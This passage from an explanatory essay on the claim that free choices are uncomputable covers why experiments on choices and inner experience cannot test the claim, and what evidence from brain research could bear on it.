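Experiments could estimate α, the paper's measure of the strength of a person's will, but only with limited accuracy. If a person does good in 7,300 of 10,000 dilemmas, α is probably within about 0.01 of 0.73. That range contains both computable and uncomputable numbers, and more trials would narrow it but never exclude all the computable ones.

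In their 2014 paper, Nayakar and Srikanth say that the only sure way to learn what someone will freely choose is to present them with the choice. In their example, nobody could have computed whether Adam would eat the forbidden apple without putting him in the garden. But the only sure way to learn what an ordinary program will do may also be to run it, if the program is computationally irreducible.

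This leaves inner experience, which *Uncomputability and free will* treats as the only direct access to free will. A person may well feel that a choice is open, but uncomputability concerns infinitely many possible situations, and nobody can feel what they would do in all of them. The 2014 paper also places the uncomputable influence in the subconscious or unconscious mind, on the grounds that conscious actions are arguably no more powerful than a Turing machine. If so, people would not be conscious of the process that is supposed to make them free.

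### What the claim still means without a test

A claim can have meaning even if nobody can test it. If every situation a customer could face is described precisely, there may be a fact about what the customer would order in each. Those facts would define a function from situations to orders, and that function would be either computable or not. Similarly, every program either stops or runs for ever, whether or not anyone can find out which.

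An untestable claim that free choices are uncomputable cannot explain what its supporters want it to explain. If free choices look the same as choices produced by chance or a complicated program, then uncomputability explains nothing that observers have noticed about them.

People who claim that every choice is computable cannot prove it from behaviour either. Both sides need evidence about how brains work, which researchers could gather without recording any choices. Measurements of noise and memory in nerve cells could support the computable view by showing that a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states. The uncomputable view would gain support if physicists discovered a specific uncomputable law and neuroscientists found that it affects nerve cells.
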